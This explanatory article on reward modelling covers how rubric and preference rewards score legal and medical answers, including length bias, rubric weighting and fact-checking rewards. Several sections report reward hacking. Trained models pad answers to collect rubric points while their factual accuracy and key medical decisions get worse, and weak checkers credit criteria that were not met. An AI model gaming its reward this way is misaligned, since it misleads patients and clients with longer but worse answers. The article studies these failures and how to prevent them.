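The dataset contains little direct evidence about correctness and completeness. Of the 156 test pairs, only four were decided by correctness and two by completeness. Half of all the pairs train a reward model to prefer answering over abstaining when the passage is available, even if the answer is wrong. About a fifth of the attempted answers fell short on faithfulness, correctness or completeness, and in law an honest abstention is often better than a wrong answer.

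The rule also shows the weakness of a strict order. An answer counts as partially supported if its conclusion is supported but a secondary claim isn't. If the passages don't mention newspapers, "No." would therefore rank above the fuller answer that ends with a false remark about them, however useful that answer's remedy is to the lawyer.

Franzone and colleagues fine-tuned several models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. The table shows how often one of the models, Ministral-8B, preferred the right answer in the legal pairs. The general data come from ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs that tests whether answers use supplied documents properly.

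| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs | 67.6% |
| General and legal pairs | 66.0% |
| Legal pairs with balanced lengths | 81.8% |
| General pairs, and legal pairs with balanced lengths | 84.9% |

Most of the difference came from balancing the lengths. In the original pairs, an abstention averaged about 11 tokens and the answer it was compared with about 100. The team had Ministral-8B replace the short texts with longer ones. It turned winning abstentions into refusals of two or three sentences, and losing abstentions into invented answers that ignored the passages. It also lengthened bare answers like "No." in the completeness pairs but kept them incomplete, so few of the terse answers at the centre of this problem remained in the data.

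The 84.9 percent figure is probably too high, because the team rewrote the test pairs in the same way. Refusals now appear mainly where refusing is right. A model could do well by preferring any refusal and, when neither answer is a refusal, rejecting whichever one reads like Ministral's invented answers, without checking whether the passages contain the evidence.

Some of the improvement carries over to other tests. On yes-or-no questions about US housing law, accuracy rose from 54 to 70 percent. The untrained model chose "Yes" almost every time, so it was right on all the questions whose answer was "Yes" and on 0.3 percent of those whose answer was "No". After training, it was right on 61 percent of the "Yes" questions and 74 percent of the "No" questions. This is good evidence about correctness because the two answers reach different conclusions but are almost the same length. On US bar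 exam questions, accuracy rose only from 56 to 61 percent, which could be chance with 117 questions.

Results from model labels may not carry over to human votes. GPT-OSS-120B had the reference answer when it labelled correctness, and the rule then gave correctness the same priority in every pair. Annotators who vote without a reference miss errors and weigh the ones they catch differently from pair to pair. When three other language models relabelled the answers, 92 percent of the pairs kept the same winner, but Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among models cannot replace checking by lawyers.

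### A score that favours short answers

Franzone and colleagues scored each answer on ContextualJudgeBench by summing the log probabilities the model gave its tokens. This score favours short answers, the reverse of the usual length bias. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose "No." is a single token to which a model assigns a probability of 0.1. Its summed log-probability is ln(0.1) = -2.30. A fuller correct answer of 13 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, scores 13 × ln(0.8) = -2.90. "No." scores higher, even though each token of the fuller answer has a much higher probability. Averaging over tokens reverses the result, to -2.30 against -0.22, which is why Franzone and colleagues used the average on their legal pairs. Direct preference optimisation subtracts the starting model's log-probability,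 which should cancel much of the effect, but the summed score leaves out that step.

The bias is plain in the results for questions answered from documents, with about 50 pairs per row.

| What the better answer does | Ministral-8B before training | After training on general and balanced legal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Is more concise | 82% | 96% |
| Is more complete | 28% | 50% |
| Stays faithful to the documents | 74% | 80% |
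| Abstains when the evidence is missing | 30% | 78% |

Training on pairs labelled for completeness raised accuracy on completeness only to chance. In 55 percent of the 40 remaining errors the team examined, the model preferred a shorter, less complete answer. The team blames the data, which has far more pairs about abstaining than about completeness. Skywork-Reward, which outputs a score directly, had the opposite bias and picked the more concise answer only 37 percent of the time. Two other specialist models favoured concise answers, so the direction of the bias depends on the model as well as the scoring method.

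### Separate ratings and one overall vote

Annotators can also rate each quality on its own scale. Each rating applies to a single answer, which avoids the problem that comparing two correct answers gives no information about the value of correctness. An annotator who knows the rule can give "No." full marks for correctness and low marks for helpfulness, and a reward model with an output for each quality can learn both ratings.

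For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better of two answers and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a general benchmark of about 3,000 comparisons.

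| Labels used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Votes, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Votes, with stronger preferences counting more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then votes with stronger preferences counting more | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them. The differences are small for a benchmark of this size, and they don't show whether separate ratings teach correctness better, because RewardBench tests only which answer a model ranks higher overall. A helpfulness rating is also an overall judgment, so the best result came from combining two kinds of overall judgment.

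Votes and ratings complement each other. Votes can separate answers with equal ratings, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of the pairs that tied on helpfulness. Ratings have a fixed meaning, with 4 for a perfectly helpful answer, whereas one of the team's vote-trained models gave scores from -33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark. Unlike a single overall score, separate ratings also let a developer decide after training that a legal answer must reach 3 for correctness before its helpfulness counts.

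Rating correctness separately from completeness doesn't help if annotators miss the error, because they will still give the fuller wrong answer high marks for correctness. Annotators may also let their overall impression affect every rating, as when crowdworkers marked off-topic answers as less factual.

### Rubrics written by experts

Experts can improve on general ratings by writing down what a good answer to each question must contain. The best-known example is HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of the same kind, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between -10 and +10 points, and the score is

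score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

with anything below 0 raised to 0. This is a weighted sum. An invented rubric for the juror question shows how it works:

- The answer says that jurors need not be excused (5 points).
- It mentions directions to the jury (3 points).
- It mentions that a judge may excuse a juror who cannot set the publicity aside (3 points).

"No." scores 5/11, or 45 percent, and the fuller correct answer scores 73 percent. The fuller wrong answer scores 0, but a wrong answer that mentioned both the directions and the exception would score 55 percent and beat "No." A fourth criterion that deducts 10 points for saying that jurors must be excused would prevent this. But the answer with the false remark about newspapers would still score 73 percent, because the rubric's author didn't anticipate that error.

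With rubrics, experts write criteria instead of judging answers. An expert who writes down an exception that answers should mention doesn't have to notice each time one omits it. Huang and colleagues found large gains from giving judges a reference answer, which suggests how valuable this can be. But listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every mistake it could contain.

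### Longer answers and rubric points

Longer answers collect more rubric points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorted criteria by whether they reward including something or avoiding errors and other faults. Criteria of the first kind carried 90 percent of the weight in RubricHub, a large set of rubrics written by language models, and 76 percent in HealthBench.

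When a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on RubricHub's medical questions with the rubric score as the reward, its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of presence criteria met rose from 28 to 42 percent, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 52 to 50 percent. Among answers to the same question, meeting presence criteria had a correlation of 0.53 with length, and meeting absence criteria had no correlation with it.

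Three strong language models compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. They preferred the trained model on 86 percent of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78 percent when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher, as expected from the earlier calculation of claims and errors.

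The judges without the rubric were told to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, so their verdict is not neutral. Many clinicians would agree with that instruction, but none judged these pairs. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's score rose from 21 to 31 percent and its answers grew by two thirds. The judges without the rubric preferred the starting model in 57 percent of the HealthBench pairs that had a clear winner.

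The model that checks the criteria can also credit answers that don't meet them. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker checker, GPT-4o-mini, the share of its newly credited criteria that all three strong models rejected rose from 39 percent early in medical training to 65 percent at the end. With a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. A common mistake was to credit an answer for mentioning the right topic when it didn't make the required claim. A checker that makes this mistake might credit the fuller wrong answer for discussing replacement jurors when the criterion requires it to state when a judge may excuse a juror.

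### Adjusting rubric scores for length

HealthBench Professional, a later version with 525 cases, corrects for length. *MDIA* (2026) reports that it subtracts 0.0000294 from a 0-to-1 score for each character beyond 2,000, so an extra 1,000 characters lower the score by about 3 points out of 100. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), evaluators apply the adjustment to each answer and limit only the final average to the 0-to-1 range, so a long answer that earns no points can score below zero and pull the average down.

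Very short answers still do badly. *MDIA* describes a medical system whose answers of under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 on the rubrics, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. Its developers then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. These averages compare different cases, so they don't show how lengthening the same answer would change its score.

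Adjusting for length can change which model scores higher. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) evaluates a medical model whose later training had no explicit limit on length. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult cases, the report adjusts scores at a higher rate, 7.8 points per 1,000 characters. After adjustment, KMed-31B scores 25 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scores 41. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700, a difference worth nearly 19 points at that rate, so KMed-31B must have been about 3 points ahead before the adjustment.

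A per-character penalty is the same for padding and a necessary warning, but the warning also gains points if the rubric rewards it. On HealthBench Professional, a 150-character sentence lowers the score by 0.44 points, but adds 10 if it meets a criterion worth a tenth of the total. Unless a wrong guess brings a further penalty, adding the sentence raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 4.4 percent chance of meeting the criterion. On HealthBench Hard, the threshold is 12 percent. The adjustment therefore discourages filler much more than guessing.

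The right length penalty is also hard to estimate. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same cases and measured how scores changed with length. The instructions changed the content as well as the length, so the estimated penalty includes the value of the extra content. The paper therefore treats its adjusted scores as a check on the results and notes that they don't remove the influence of length.

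### Stopping easy points from replacing hard ones

Long answers may be a symptom of a problem with scoring by adding up points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B using a weighted sum of points from medical rubrics as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

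Because the reward is a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to it as a correct decision about emergency care, and the reminder is much easier to write. Before any training, the team edited the starting model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item raised it by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42 percent did not improve its decisions.

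The team grouped related criteria and gave points for a group only if the answer met all of them. This recovered about a third of the loss without changing the wording of the criteria. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the main-decision score to 36.8 and the case-specific score to 35.0. Both are higher than with the weighted sum, but the main-decision score is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model did all the scoring.

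Grouping rubric items doesn't necessarily keep a terse correct answer from losing to a fuller wrong one. If the juror rubric puts the conclusion and the remedy in one group, "No." gets no points because it lacks the remedy. The better-informed wrong answer gets 3 of the 11 points for the exception, so it scores higher. To prevent this, the rubric has to withhold every other point when the conclusion is wrong, which is a strict order applied to the conclusion alone.

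In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) add a measure of precision to the reward. They treat the share of rubric points earned as recall. To measure precision, they split the answer into units of about a sentence and calculate the share that are both correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. Sentences that address the same criterion share the credit, so repetition lowers precision. The reward is F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

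For the juror rubric, "No." has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.45, so its reward is 0.63. The fuller correct answer gets 0.84. The answer with the false remark scores 73 on rubric points alone, compared with 45 for "No.", but the error in its second sentence lowers its precision to 0.5 and its reward to 0.59, just below the reward for "No."

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with several rewards. GPT-5.4 judged the results.

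| Reward | Rubric recall | Precision | Average characters | Comparisons won against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | |
| Rubric points | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Rubric points, with two added criteria for correctness and necessity | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference of a language model | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
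| Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Adding criteria for correctness and necessity to the weighted sum made little difference, presumably because a model can make up for failing them by meeting others. The harmonic mean of precision and recall doesn't allow this, since it stays low if either is low. When the team used a simple average instead, recall fell to 26.2 percent, because high precision could make up for leaving things out.

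The harmonic mean won its comparisons under the same judging instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which favour accurate answers over long ones, but it did even better under different instructions. A greater concern is that "necessary" means necessary for this rubric. A true and important warning missing from the rubric would lower the reward, whereas under plain rubric points it would earn nothing.

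### Rewards that check facts

Instead of relying on a rubric, developers can check an answer's claims against search results during training. Rewarding only the share of claims with support is risky, because one correct claim gets the same perfect score as fifty. A policy could then learn to say very little. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, from Meta, therefore combines three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

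T is the number of claims in the answer, F is the number of those claims that are supported, and λ and μ are weights. The logarithm makes each additional claim worth less than the one before. A language model compares the answer with one from the starting model to check quality and relevance.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions.

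| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Comparisons won against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

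Rewarding support alone did not make answers less detailed here, perhaps because of the formula. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero, but it also means that an answer with only one claim, which is supported, scores 0.5, while an answer with fifteen supported claims out of fifteen scores 0.94. The reward for support therefore already included a small reward for detail.

The answers became less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. An explicit reward for detail made this worse. The team's main model has no separate reward for detail, and its reward combines support with relevance. For the juror question, such a reward would favour the fuller correct answer over "No." because it makes a second supported claim, while the comparison with a reference answer should discourage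 a history of juries.

The evidence comes entirely from automatic checks. The team notes that having people verify the claims would cost about $4 per answer.

### Combining preferences with checks

Human preferences are still useful for qualities that neither a rubric nor a fact check covers, such as clear explanation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds one reward from a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question, a reward model trained on preferences to keep answers readable, and a penalty for excessive length.

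The jurors' votes gave the correct answer "No." a score of 0, the fuller wrong answer 0.41 and the fuller correct answer 1.39. If a program can check the conclusion against an answer key, a bonus of more than 0.41 for a correct conclusion puts "No." above the wrong answer. The fuller correct answer gets the same bonus, so it stays 1.39 ahead of "No." The votes then determine only the order of answers with the same conclusion.

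The size of the bonus matters because the model may learn to produce a wrong answer that the reward model scores much higher than 0.41. A developer might instead give wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct ones their preference score. This can fail because preference scores have no zero point, so both correct answers could score below 0 and rank below the wrong one.

One solution is to convert each preference score into the probability of beating a fixed reference answer before applying the check. With "No." as the reference, "No." gets 0.5, the fuller correct answer gets 0.8, and the wrong answer gets 0 because it fails the check. Adding a constant to all the preference scores doesn't change these rewards. However, the answer with the false remark about newspapers would also pass a check of the conclusion, so its reward would still depend on whether annotators had noticed the error.
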